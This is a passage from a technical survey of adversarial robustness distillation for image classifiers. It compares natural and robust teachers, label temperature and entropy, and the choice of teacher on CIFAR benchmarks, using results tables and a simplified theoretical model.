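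MTARD uses a natural teacher and a robust teacher, while RSLAD uses only the same robust teacher. On CIFAR-10, the natural teacher was a ResNet-56 with 93.18% natural accuracy. The ResNet-18 student's natural accuracy was 87.36% with MTARD and 83.99% with RSLAD. Its robust accuracy depended on the attack. The last column shows the difference in weighted accuracy, which is the plain average of natural and robust accuracy.

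| Attack | RSLAD | MTARD | Change in weighted accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 60.41% | 61.20% | +2.08 |
| PGD, 20 steps, as in TRADES | 55.73% | 53.60% | +0.62 |
| PGD, 20 steps, standard | 53.94% | 50.73% | +0.08 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 30 steps | 52.67% | 48.57% | −0.36 |

MTARD's advantage shrinks as attacks get stronger and disappears under the strongest. With a MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-10, MTARD's natural accuracy was 6.06 points higher than RSLAD's, but its accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack was 8.36 points lower.

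Zhao and colleagues argue that black-box attacks better reflect real use, since attackers rarely have a model's weights. Under Square Attack alone, the MTARD ResNet-18 kept 79.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 72.10% for RSLAD. But the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the same network's accuracy to 48.57%, so many of the images it classified correctly under Square Attack have adversarial examples. When an attack misses most of these examples, accuracy stays close to natural accuracy, which is higher for MTARD.

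### Balancing the teachers' temperatures

A natural teacher is much more confident than a robust one, so the MTARD student is trained to make nearly certain predictions on a clean image and far less certain ones on its adversarial version. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (Zhao, Wang and Wei, 2023) adds a temperature rule to address this. The resulting method, B-MTARD, keeps the two-part loss and the adjustable weights.

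Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation Through Dual Teachers*, write the temperature rule as

$$\tau_{\mathrm{nat}}\leftarrow\tau_{\mathrm{nat}}-0.001\,\mathrm{sign}\big(H(T_{\mathrm{nat}}(x))-H(S(x))\big)$$

Here $H$ is entropy. The robust teacher has its own temperature, which follows the same rule on adversarial images. If a teacher's label has less entropy than the student's output, that teacher's temperature goes up by 0.001, which softens the label, and if the label has more entropy, the temperature goes down.

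If the natural teacher gives a picture of a cat the logits (10, 5, 0) for cat, dog and truck, the label's entropy at temperature 1 is 0.04. A student that outputs (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) has an entropy of 0.80. The temperature would therefore rise from 1 to about 4.7, where the two entropies match. That takes about 3,700 updates, or between nine and ten passes through CIFAR-10 with one update per batch of 128 images.

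The result is close to the temperature of 5 that Chen and Lee chose for LTD, but only because of the numbers in the example. Unlike a fixed temperature, the rule's temperature follows the student's entropy while the student learns to match the teacher's label. This is a weakness because the clean part of the loss then doesn't determine how confident the student becomes, which depends instead on the adversarial part and the starting temperature.

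Takahashi and colleagues list B-MTARD beside several single-teacher methods. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack.

| Method | Teacher | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, weighted | CIFAR-100, natural | CIFAR-100, robust | CIFAR-100, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | None | 83.40% | 47.76% | 65.6% | 56.21% | 25.48% | 40.8% |
| TRADES | None | 83.51% | 49.75% | 66.6% | 57.37% | 24.94% | 41.2% |
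| ARD | Robust | 84.02% | 50.28% | 67.2% | 59.08% | 27.26% | 43.2% |
| RSLAD | Robust | 83.40% | 51.49% | 67.4% | 58.05% | 28.39% | 43.2% |
| B-MTARD | Both | 89.52% | 45.12% | 67.3% | 65.25% | 23.06% | 44.2% |

On both datasets, B-MTARD has by far the highest natural accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy, lower even than that of standard adversarial training. RSLAD's CIFAR-10 score matches the one Zi and colleagues published, so the table probably collects results from different training runs. Differences between runs could explain a gap of about a point, but not the gap of more than five points in robust accuracy between B-MTARD and RSLAD on each dataset.

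The natural teacher may not explain all of that deficit. MTARD and B-MTARD also differ from RSLAD in having the robust teacher label adversarial images instead of clean ones, and in using the true label in the attack. Making either change alone to RSLAD lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack by more than 1.5 points.

Al-Najjar and colleagues trained students with only a natural teacher and no hard labels. On CIFAR-100, their ResNet-18 with a teacher weight of 0.4 came within 0.3 points of B-MTARD in both natural and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the same method gave 1.8 points less natural accuracy than B-MTARD but 3.9 points more robust accuracy. The two groups trained differently, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows no clear benefit from B-MTARD's robust teacher.

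### How the weighted score can rise while robustness falls

An image gets full credit in the weighted score if the model classifies it correctly under attack, since it then also counts as correct without an attack, and half credit if the model gets it right only without an attack. A natural teacher can therefore raise the score by helping the student correctly classify unattacked images it would otherwise get wrong, even if the student becomes no more robust.

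The weighted score can also rise when robust accuracy falls, as long as natural accuracy rises by more. On CIFAR-100, B-MTARD's natural accuracy was 7.20 points higher than RSLAD's and its robust accuracy was 5.33 points lower, so its weighted score was 0.9 points higher. At equal weights, even a naturally trained ResNet-18 with no robustness scores 47.3% on CIFAR-10.

B-MTARD's lead depends on the choice to weight clean and robust accuracy equally. If robust accuracy made up more than about 57% of the score, RSLAD would score higher on CIFAR-100. Takahashi and colleagues use the harmonic mean, twice the product of the two accuracies divided by their sum, which is low when either accuracy is low. By that measure, B-MTARD scores 34.1 on CIFAR-100 and RSLAD scores 38.1.

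The choice of attack matters just as much. On CIFAR-10, B-MTARD's weighted score is 3.2 points higher than RSLAD's under FGSM and 1.2 points higher under PGD, but 0.1 points lower under AutoAttack. Weighted scores from weak attacks therefore favour methods that mainly improve natural accuracy.

### Both teachers with averaged weights

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined the two kinds of teacher for a different purpose, to stop robust overfitting. Both teachers have the student's architecture. According to AI-Scholar's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression*, the loss is a weighted sum of three terms: ordinary adversarial training on the true label, distillation from an adversarially trained model, and distillation from a naturally trained one.

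The method also uses stochastic weight averaging, which averages the student's weights from several points in training. Testing uses only the averaged network, so it takes no extra computation. The averaging is meant to smooth the student's weights, while the teachers are meant to smooth its outputs.

Across several datasets and training methods, Chen and colleagues report gains of 3.72 to 6.68 points in natural accuracy and 0.22 to 2.03 points in robust accuracy. These are gains for the whole package. Dong and colleagues provide a partial breakdown for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

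| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 82.67% | 47.35% |
| Robust teacher, fixed temperature and mixing weight | 82.89% | 48.76% |
| Robust teacher, tuned temperature and mixing weight | 84.26% | 49.05% |
| Robust and natural teachers with weight averaging | 85.06% | 49.98% |

With fixed settings, the robust teacher alone barely changed natural accuracy. Adding the natural teacher and weight averaging raised natural accuracy by 2.17 points and robust accuracy by 1.22 points. Dong and colleagues added both at once, so these results don't show which one produced the robust gain. Weight averaging is a plausible source, since it is commonly used to reduce robust overfitting and doesn't need a teacher.

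Tuning the robust teacher's labels recovered much of the natural accuracy without a natural teacher. It also nearly eliminated robust overfitting, so the natural teacher that Chen and colleagues used to reduce overfitting isn't needed for that purpose.

Natural accuracy can also improve without a natural teacher. In *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022), a WideResNet-28 student learned from a robust teacher of the same size. On CIFAR-10, the student had higher AutoAttack accuracy than its teacher (60.55% versus 58.18%) and slightly higher natural accuracy (88.09% versus 87.78%). A fair test of adding a natural teacher therefore needs a baseline that already uses a good robust teacher.

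### Adding a natural teacher to a robust-teacher method

Takahashi and colleagues come closest to that test. They start from Information Bottleneck Distillation (IBD), in which a robust teacher supervises both the student's outputs and its intermediate features. An information bottleneck keeps the information in the input that helps predict the label and discards the rest. IBD uses feature matching as a substitute for the discarding step.

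Their first method, Double Distillation, gives the clean image to a natural teacher:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(T_{\mathrm{nat}}(x),S(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(T_{\mathrm{rob}}(x'),S(x')\big)+\beta\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\big(t_i(x')-s_j(x')\big)^2$$

The last term matches the student's features $s_j$ on the adversarial image to the robust teacher's features $t_i$. The learned attention weights $A_{ij}$ set how strongly each teacher layer guides each student layer. With $\alpha=0.9$, the natural teacher's label has one ninth the weight of the robust teacher's. Joint Distillation, the second method, also matches the student's features on clean images to the natural teacher's features.

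The student was a ResNet-18. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in percent. Training for the third row used 20 attack steps instead of 10 and did not apply the usual penalty on large weights to some parts of the model.

| Setup | IBD, robust teacher only | Double Distillation | Joint Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.25 / 51.81 | 84.08 / 51.69 | 84.02 / 51.89 |
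| CIFAR-10, no attention weights | 83.25 / 51.93 | 84.38 / 51.22 | 84.04 / 51.36 |
| CIFAR-10, lighter penalty | 83.62 / 51.78 | 84.37 / 51.40 | 84.38 / 51.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.28 / 29.04 | 59.09 / 28.26 | 59.45 / 28.79 |

The natural teacher raised natural accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 0.75 to 1.17 points. Robust accuracy fell in seven of them, by 0.12 to 0.78 points, and rose by 0.08 in the eighth. Takahashi and colleagues don't report repeated runs, and some of the robust changes are small enough to be due to chance. But the changes are nearly all in the same direction, and none of them suggests that the natural teacher adds robustness.

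IBD's loss uses the same teacher label for the clean and adversarial terms, whereas the new methods query the robust teacher on the adversarial image. Part of the small loss in robustness may come from this difference.

Changing the weight on the clean label gave results that support the same conclusion. When Takahashi and colleagues tripled it from 0.05 to 0.15, Double Distillation gained 0.63 points of natural accuracy but lost 0.40 points under AutoAttack. IBD, whose clean label comes from the robust teacher, gained 0.46 points of natural accuracy and 0.31 points under AutoAttack. More weight on clean images reduced robustness only when the natural teacher labelled them, although differences this small need repeated runs to confirm.

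Takahashi and colleagues also added B-MTARD's two balancing rules to their methods:

| Method | Natural, fixed weights | Natural, balanced | AutoAttack, fixed weights | AutoAttack, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Distillation | 84.08% | 85.12% | 51.69% | 50.37% |
| Joint Distillation | 84.02% | 86.77% | 51.89% | 47.14% |

Balancing reduced robustness more than it raised natural accuracy. The likely reason is the weight rule. If both losses fall at similar rates, the rule moves both weights towards 0.5, five times the clean label's previous weight of 0.1. The effect is larger in Joint Distillation, perhaps because the student there also copies the natural teacher's features, and De Palma found that natural features made students harder to certify. Because the experiment turned on both rules together, finding out whether the temperature rule helped or hurt would require a run with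 fixed weights and adjustable temperatures.

Larger students seem to benefit more from a second teacher. With 21 million parameters, the Double Distillation student had 1.04 points more natural accuracy than the IBD student and almost the same robustness. With 1 million parameters, the two were level on both measures. A small network may not have the capacity to learn from two teachers that disagree.

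Deng, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers*, tested three groups of teachers with different architectures on CIFAR-100. The group with only natural teachers gave the lowest weighted accuracy, and the best group had two robust teachers, a WideResNet and a vision transformer. This is weak evidence about natural teachers, because the ones tested were also inaccurate, classifying 60% and 72% of the training images correctly. The students also use random dropout when classifying images, which can obstruct gradient attacks, and Deng and colleagues tested them with only two of AutoAttack's components.

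### What the second teacher costs

Adversarial training with ten PGD steps needs ten forward and backward passes through the network for the attack and one for the update, while ordinary training needs only the update pass. Training a robust teacher therefore takes roughly ten times as much compute as training a natural teacher of the same size for the same number of epochs. The table gives the compute for these passes as a multiple of what a natural teacher needs. It leaves out the passes that produce the labels, which take less compute.

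| Teachers | Training the teachers | Training the student | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Robust only | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Both | 12 | 11 | 23 |

Adding a natural teacher to a robust one raises the total by only about 5%, so even a one-point gain in natural accuracy may justify it. Adding a robust teacher to a natural one almost doubles the total.

The labels add more training time when the teacher is much larger than the student. Takahashi and colleagues trained IBD in 260 minutes on an Nvidia H100, and their dual-teacher methods took about 1.5 times as long. Their natural teacher on CIFAR-10 was a WideResNet-34-10 with about four times as many parameters as the student. A smaller teacher, such as MTARD's ResNet-56, would add less.

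Several things can reduce the computation needed for a robust teacher. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) puts the computation for training with a single-step attack at only about 1.5 times that of ordinary training, although such training needs care to avoid sudden losses of robustness. One robust teacher can also supervise many students, and researchers can often download one. For CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues used a published WideResNet-70-16 as their robust teacher. If every network had to be trained from scratch, a student with only a natural teacher would take about half as much computation as a student with both teachers. On CIFAR-100, the student that Al-Najjar and colleagues trained with only a natural teacher was as good as B-MTARD's.

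## Which properties of a teacher's labels predict a robust student?

The most robust teacher that researchers can download may be a poor choice. In experiments with robust teachers, students became more robust when the teacher was uncertain about the training images that the student couldn't learn to classify robustly. This uncertainty seems to be a better guide to choosing a teacher than the teacher's own robustness. In this section, "label quality" therefore means how well the labels suit the student. None of these experiments used a natural teacher, so applying the result to natural teachers is an inference.

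### Stronger teachers, weaker students

In 2025, Lee and Chung used 15 robust networks from RobustBench to teach a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They looked closely at four of these teachers, from Bartoldson et al., Rebuffi et al., Gowal et al., and Chen and Lee. The students in the table trained with RSLAD, in which the teacher labels only clean images. The last column shows how much accuracy under PGD each student lost between its best checkpoint and the end of training.

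| Teacher | Teacher's network | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Student's late loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 |
| Rebuffi | WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 |
| Gowal | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 |
| LTD | WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 |

The weakest of the four teachers produced the strongest student. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher reached 46.46%, outperforming the strongest teacher's student.

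Zi and colleagues found that stronger teachers stop improving students beyond a certain point, an effect called robust saturation. They thought small students lacked the capacity to imitate much larger networks. Lee and Chung later found that the teacher's size explains little. Averaged over six distillation methods, four teachers with the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture produced students with robust accuracies from 41.81% to 48.50%. Students reached 45.37% with a ResNet-18 teacher, which was no larger than the student, and 50.20% with a WideResNet-70-16 teacher, which had 24 times as many parameters.

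The teacher's own robustness explains little either. Across all 15 teachers, the correlation between a teacher's AutoAttack accuracy and its students' average is about −0.3, calculated from the published figures.

### Confident labels and adversarial variance

The Bartoldson and Gowal teachers were much more confident than the other two on images attacked to fool the student. To connect this confidence with robust overfitting, Lee and Chung measured adversarial variance, which is how much a student's outputs under attack depend on which images it trained on.

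They split the CIFAR-10 training set into two random halves and trained one student on each half with the same teacher. They then attacked each student on the same test images. Let $\hat y$ be a student's output under attack and $\bar y$ the geometric mean of the students' outputs, rescaled to sum to 1. The expected cross-entropy with the test label $y$ has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,\hat y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[H(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,\bar y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar y\,\|\,\hat y)\big]$$

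The first part is the entropy of the label, which is zero for a one-hot label. The second is the bias, the error that the students share. The third is the adversarial variance. For example, if one student outputs (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.5, 0.5), their rescaled geometric mean is (0.75, 0.25) and the variance is 0.11. If both students output (0.75, 0.25), the variance is zero.

Adversarial variance was 0.006 with the LTD teacher, 0.027 with Rebuffi's, 0.083 with Bartoldson's and 0.306 with Gowal's. Late loss of robustness followed the same order. Using more splits or smaller subsets of the data changed the values but not the teachers' ranking.

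Comparing four teachers that differ in many ways can't show that confidence causes the variance. Lee and Chung therefore mixed a growing share of the true label into the output of a single teacher, Rebuffi's. Adversarial variance rose steadily with that share, and robust overfitting rose with it. The teacher's architecture and training data stayed the same, so they can't explain the change. This is the strongest evidence in the 2025 study that confident labels do harm, although it comes from one teacher.

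This result seems to conflict with Dong and colleagues' finding that mixing in the true label helps. But they mixed in only a small share of it, partly to correct their teacher's mistakes on adversarial images. When a teacher makes few mistakes, mixing in the true label mostly raises the labels' confidence.

### Attacks that transfer to the teacher

Lee and Chung also asked whether an attack built against the student affects the teacher in the same way as an attack built against the teacher itself. Let $\delta_S$ be the student's perturbation and $\delta_T$ the teacher's. An attack counts as transferable if

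$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\big)\ge\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

This means the teacher's output under the student's attack is closer to its output under its own attack than to its clean output. Suppose there are only two classes, and a teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 on the clean image and 0.60 under its own attack. If the student's attack lowers the probability to 0.70, the divergence is 0.32 from the clean output and 0.02 from the output under the teacher's own attack, so the student's attack is transferable. If it lowers the probability to 0.94, the divergences are 0.001 and 0.31, so the attack is not transferable.

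An attack can transfer to the teacher without causing it to misclassify the image, and misclassification is rare. The Bartoldson and Gowal teachers still classified about 99% of training images correctly when the images were perturbed to attack their students.

The share of transferable attacks was 98% for the LTD teacher, 68% for Rebuffi's, 20% for Bartoldson's and 15% for Gowal's. Across all 15 teachers, this share had a correlation of about 0.94 with the students' average AutoAttack accuracy. The correlation was still 0.92 without the two LTD teachers, so the pattern doesn't depend on them.

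Transfer is less useful for choosing a teacher in advance because it also depends on the student. Lee and Chung raised the share of attacks that transferred to the Bartoldson teacher from 20% to 33% by changing only how the student was trained. Attacks on an overfitted student may no longer affect the teacher, so a low share could partly result from poor training.

The change in training, called Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD), weights each image's loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked image, so images with confident labels contribute little to training. With the Bartoldson teacher, SAAD students reached 50.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.94% for the best earlier method. Adversarial variance fell from 0.083 to 0.039, and the drop in robustness late in training shrank from 5.44 points to 0.93.

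SAAD also averages the student's weights, which accounts for much of the gain. With the Gowal teacher, averaging alone raised the best earlier method's score from 44.76% to 48.18%, and SAAD reached 50.35%. With an LTD teacher, whose labels are already uncertain, SAAD beat the same method by only 0.14 points.

### Images that a student can't learn robustly

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, look for the cause of poor transfer in particular training images. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using six methods with ten random starts each. The methods were standard adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with each of four robust teachers. They took each network's checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy and attacked it on every training image with ten-step PGD.

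All 60 networks classified 21,899 of the 50,000 images correctly under attack, and all 60 failed on 5,217. Lee and Chung call the second group robustly unlearnable. Whether an image is unlearnable depends on the student and the attack. A MobileNetV2 had 8,979 such images and a WideResNet-28-10 had 1,697, so most of the ResNet-18's unlearnable images can't simply be mislabelled or too unclear to classify. For the ResNet-18, the number of unlearnable images rose from 38 at a perturbation limit of 2/255 to 7,865 at 10/255.

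The networks can still memorise these images if training continues. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and ran standard adversarial training on the whole dataset. The network reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on these images, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images made the network much worse.

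For this student, then, the correct label of an unlearnable image is about as useful as a random one. This extends the label-noise argument to images that are correctly labelled and clear to any person, but that the student can fit only by memorising accidental details.

### A two-layer model of the failure

Lee and Chung prove that a confident teacher can cause this memorisation in a simplified model with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each image consists of several patches, each a list of $d$ numbers. One patch contains a signal and the rest contain random noise. The signal is $\alpha y\,\mathbf u$ in a learnable image and $\alpha y\,\mathbf v$ in an unlearnable one, where $\alpha$ is the signal's strength and $\mathbf u$ and $\mathbf v$ are perpendicular directions.

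The student is a two-layer network with weight vectors $\mathbf w_r$. Its output simplifies to a sum of cubes over weights and patches:

$$f(\mathbf X)=\sum_{r}\sum_{p}\langle \mathbf w_r,\mathbf x_p\rangle^3$$

A positive output means class +1. The weights have no component along $\mathbf v$, so the signal in an unlearnable image doesn't affect the student's output. Two robust teachers are confident and correct on learnable images. On unlearnable images, the confident teacher is just as confident in the correct class, while the uncertain teacher gives each class a probability of one half.

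Write $q$ for the label's probability of the correct class and $z=y f$ for the student's margin, which is positive when the student is right. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is

$$\sigma(z)-q,\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

On an unlearnable image, the student initially responds only to noise, so its margin is near zero and $\sigma(z)$ is near 0.5. With the uncertain teacher, $q=0.5$ and the derivative is about zero, so the student learns almost nothing from the image. With the confident teacher, $q$ is close to 1 and the derivative is about −0.5, so training pushes the margin up. The student can raise it only by responding more strongly to that image's noise patches.

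The theorem states that, with high probability, both students learn the useful signal $\mathbf u$. With the uncertain teacher, the student's responses to noise stay about as small as at the start, and its robust error on new learnable images approaches zero. With the confident teacher, the student memorises noise from at least one unlearnable image, and its robust error on new learnable images is at least about one half. Memorising a noise pattern makes the student vulnerable on unrelated images because an attacker can add a faint copy of the pattern to them. Each of the image's $d$ numbers changes only slightly, but together the changes can outweigh the signal.

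The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The dimension $d$ must be at least of the order of the number of training images squared. For 50,000 images that is 2.5 billion, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers.
- The number of unlearnable images can grow no faster than the logarithm of $d$. In CIFAR-10 they are a tenth of the data for a ResNet-18.
- A confident teacher's output must be at least of the order of $d$, far beyond any real logit.
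- The perturbation limit must be larger than the noise but smaller than the signal.
- The attack during training changes only the signal patch, whereas the attack at test time can change any patch.
- The guarantee for the uncertain teacher covers a limited training time, although this is longer than the student of the confident teacher needs to memorise noise.

The restriction on the training attack may be the most important of these. Because of it, the student never trains against changes to the noise patches, and the test attack exploits those changes. Lee and Chung regard the restriction as an idealisation that makes the failure more striking, but a student trained against the full attack might rely less on noise.

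Experiments suggest that the mechanism also works under less extreme conditions. Lee and Chung simulated the model with 200 images, a dimension of 100 and a teacher output of 10. Under both standard adversarial training and the confident teacher, students reached perfect robust training accuracy, but their robust test accuracy collapsed. The uncertain teacher's student stayed robust.

They then built CIFAR-10 training sets in which up to 20% of the images were unlearnable. Robust overfitting increased with the share of unlearnable images, both in standard adversarial training and with the Gowal teacher. With an LTD teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable and robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, as one would expect if the student did not fit the unlearnable images.

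Real networks also lose robustness in the way the theorem describes. Between the best checkpoint and the end of standard adversarial training, a ResNet-18 stopped classifying 10.2% of the test images correctly under attack. It still classified more than 95% of those images correctly without an attack. It had kept the useful features but become sensitive to small changes in the image.

### One confident and one uncertain teacher

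Lee and Chung compared a confident teacher with an uncertain one under five distillation methods, each with a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. The confident teacher, a WideResNet-70-16 from Gowal and colleagues, had 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack. The uncertain teacher, an LTD WideResNet-34-20, had 57.71%.

Their outputs on the unlearnable images had average entropies of 0.059 and 1.882. With ten classes, these correspond to labels with about 0.99 and 0.46 on the top class and the rest spread evenly.

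Three of the methods in the table have not been described yet. IAD relies less on the teacher where it is unreliable under attack. AdaAD uses the teacher both to build the attack and to label the attacked image. IGDM also matches how the teacher's and student's outputs change under a perturbation. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training, followed by the percentage points of robust accuracy lost since the best checkpoint.

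| Method | AutoAttack, confident teacher | AutoAttack, uncertain teacher | Late loss, confident | Late loss, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% | 8.04 | 0.40 |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% | 7.62 | 0.71 |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% | 7.42 | 0.31 |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% | 8.03 | 0.50 |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% | 5.06 | 0.71 |
| Average | 40.68% | 50.59% | 7.23 | 0.53 |

Changing the teacher made a difference of 8.2 to 11.6 points, more than changing the method did. Average natural accuracy was also slightly higher with the uncertain teacher, at 85.10% against 84.33%.

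Early stopping would narrow the gap between the two groups of students. At the end of training, they averaged 42.46% and 54.97% accuracy under PGD, a difference of 12.5 points. Adding back the accuracy they lost after their best checkpoints gives about 49.7% and 55.5%, a difference of 5.8 points. About half of the uncertain teacher's advantage therefore comes from preventing robust overfitting.

Varying the perturbation limit is a good way to test the explanation. If unlearnable images cause the harm, the choice of teacher should matter little at limits where few images are unlearnable. The table shows the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 students at several limits. This is probably PGD accuracy, since it is close to Lee and Chung's PGD results elsewhere. The number after each teacher's name is its entropy on the unlearnable images.

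| Limit | Unlearnable images | LTD (1.906) | Rebuffi (1.582) | Bartoldson (0.872) | Gowal (0.198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 81.42% | 79.89% | 79.46% |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 71.13% | 66.70% | 65.47% |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 62.12% | 55.05% | 52.34% |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 53.48% | 44.39% | 41.85% |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 44.46% | 37.27% | 35.31% |

At 2/255, all four students are within two points of each other. From 4/255 upwards, they rank in the order of their teachers' entropy, and at 8/255 the spread is almost 14 points. This is what the explanation predicts, although other things also change with the limit, since a stronger attack makes the whole task harder.

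### The entropy test

Training 60 networks to find the unlearnable images would be an expensive way to choose a teacher. Lee and Chung propose a cheaper test that needs only one:

1. Train a reference network with standard adversarial training and keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies under PGD.
3. Show the attacked versions of those images to each candidate teacher and average the entropy of its outputs.
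4. Choose the teacher with the highest average.

Lee and Chung applied the test to 19 robust networks. The teachers' scores correlated strongly (above 0.9) with their students' robust accuracy, whether the reference network came from standard adversarial training or from TRADES. The teachers' own natural and robust accuracy predicted little.

High entropy isn't enough by itself. A network that gave every class the same probability on every image would get the highest possible score but teach the student nothing. The test works in these experiments because all 19 candidates are good classifiers, so they are either uncertain about only some of the images or only moderately uncertain.

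The correlation also doesn't show that uncertainty on the unlearnable images makes the student robust, because a teacher with softer labels everywhere would score well too. The comparisons between real teachers don't separate these two kinds of softness, but the theorem does, because its uncertain teacher is fully confident on learnable images.

### LTD networks as teachers

The best teacher in each comparison was an LTD network, which had itself learned from a natural teacher's softened labels. In the 2025 study, the two LTD networks ranked first and second of the 15 teachers, and their students averaged 51.87% and 50.34% over six methods. The second-ranked network was also the uncertain teacher in the five-method comparison.

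This suggests that softened natural labels can produce a robust network whose own labels are unusually good for teaching. If so, natural teachers have a benefit that the LTD students' accuracy doesn't reflect.

The comparisons can't establish that the natural labels were responsible, because the teachers differ in too many other ways. Chen and Lee trained these LTD networks with AWP and no extra images. The confident Gowal teacher was trained on 100 million synthetic images and has a different architecture from either LTD network. A WideResNet-34-10 trained with AWP and one-hot labels would be the obvious control. Chen and Lee compared LTD with such a network, but neither list of teachers includes it.

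A network can also be a good teacher without being trained on natural soft labels. Rebuffi's network wasn't trained with LTD, but its students averaged 50.20%, almost the same as those of the second LTD network.

Stopping a teacher's training early can have a similar effect. Lee and Chung trained one ResNet-18 and used two of its checkpoints to teach new networks of the same architecture. The checkpoint with the best robust accuracy reduced robust overfitting in its student, while the final, overfitted checkpoint increased it. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* also reports that an early-stopped robust teacher gives a more robust student of the same size, though with somewhat lower natural accuracy. It attributes the gain partly to the teacher being less confident and partly to it having memorised less. These comparisons keep architecture and data the same,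 but the earlier checkpoint is often more robust as well as less confident.

### What this implies for natural teachers

Neither study tested a naturally trained teacher, and their appendices list only robust networks from RobustBench and similar sources. Lee and Chung deliberately kept only teachers that were more robust than the student could become without a teacher.

The theorem still applies to a natural teacher in one respect. In the model, the teacher influences the student only through its outputs on clean training images, so a natural teacher with the same outputs as the confident robust teacher would produce the same student.

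Real natural teachers probably have such outputs, since they have usually memorised their training images. They can also use fragile patterns, such as a cat's fur texture, that a robust student cannot rely on. If the cat's shape is hard to make out, the image is easy for the teacher but robustly unlearnable for the student, so the teacher's label is confident when it should be uncertain.

The available results only partly support this. Nearly one-hot labels should give about the same result as standard adversarial training, and Lee and Chung found this with the Gowal teacher. Four distillation methods reached between 40.57% and 40.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 40.85% for standard adversarial training.

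The student that Zi and colleagues trained on natural labels also ended close to standard adversarial training. But it lost less than a point after its best checkpoint, whereas students of confident robust teachers typically lost five to eight. Its robustness was already limited at that checkpoint, so memorising unlearnable images late in training can't be the main cause.

LTD also differs from the model in its loss. The theorem covers a loss that matches the student's adversarial output directly to the teacher's label, whereas LTD matches only the clean output to that label and trains the adversarial output through self-alignment. An LTD student can therefore keep its confidence low on an image it can't classify robustly, though its loss on the clean version is then larger. This may be how LTD networks become good teachers. The natural labels limit their confidence on every image, and self-alignment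 lowers it further on the images they can't learn robustly.

Raising the natural teacher's temperature softens all the labels, including those for learnable images. Suppose there are two classes and the teacher's logits differ by 12 on a learnable image and by 10 on an unlearnable one. At temperature 5, the labels give the correct class probabilities of 0.92 and 0.88. At temperature 20, they give it 0.65 and 0.62. In the two-layer model, the ideal would be close to 1 for the learnable image and 0.5 for the unlearnable one. No single temperature comes near that, because one high enough to make the second label sufficiently uncertain also removes most of the information from the first.

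Chen and Lee propose using a second classifier to set a temperature for each image. If the aim is to protect the student from unlearnable images, this classifier should be a robust network, like the reference network in the entropy test, because another naturally trained network would probably be confident about the same images as the teacher.

Softening the labels of hard images could also do harm, because Zhao and colleagues improved the worst classes by giving them sharper labels than the easy classes. Their method adjusted labels for whole classes, and a hard class still contains many learnable images, so the two findings may be compatible. The best rule might be to keep labels sharp on difficult images the student can learn and soften them only on those it can't.
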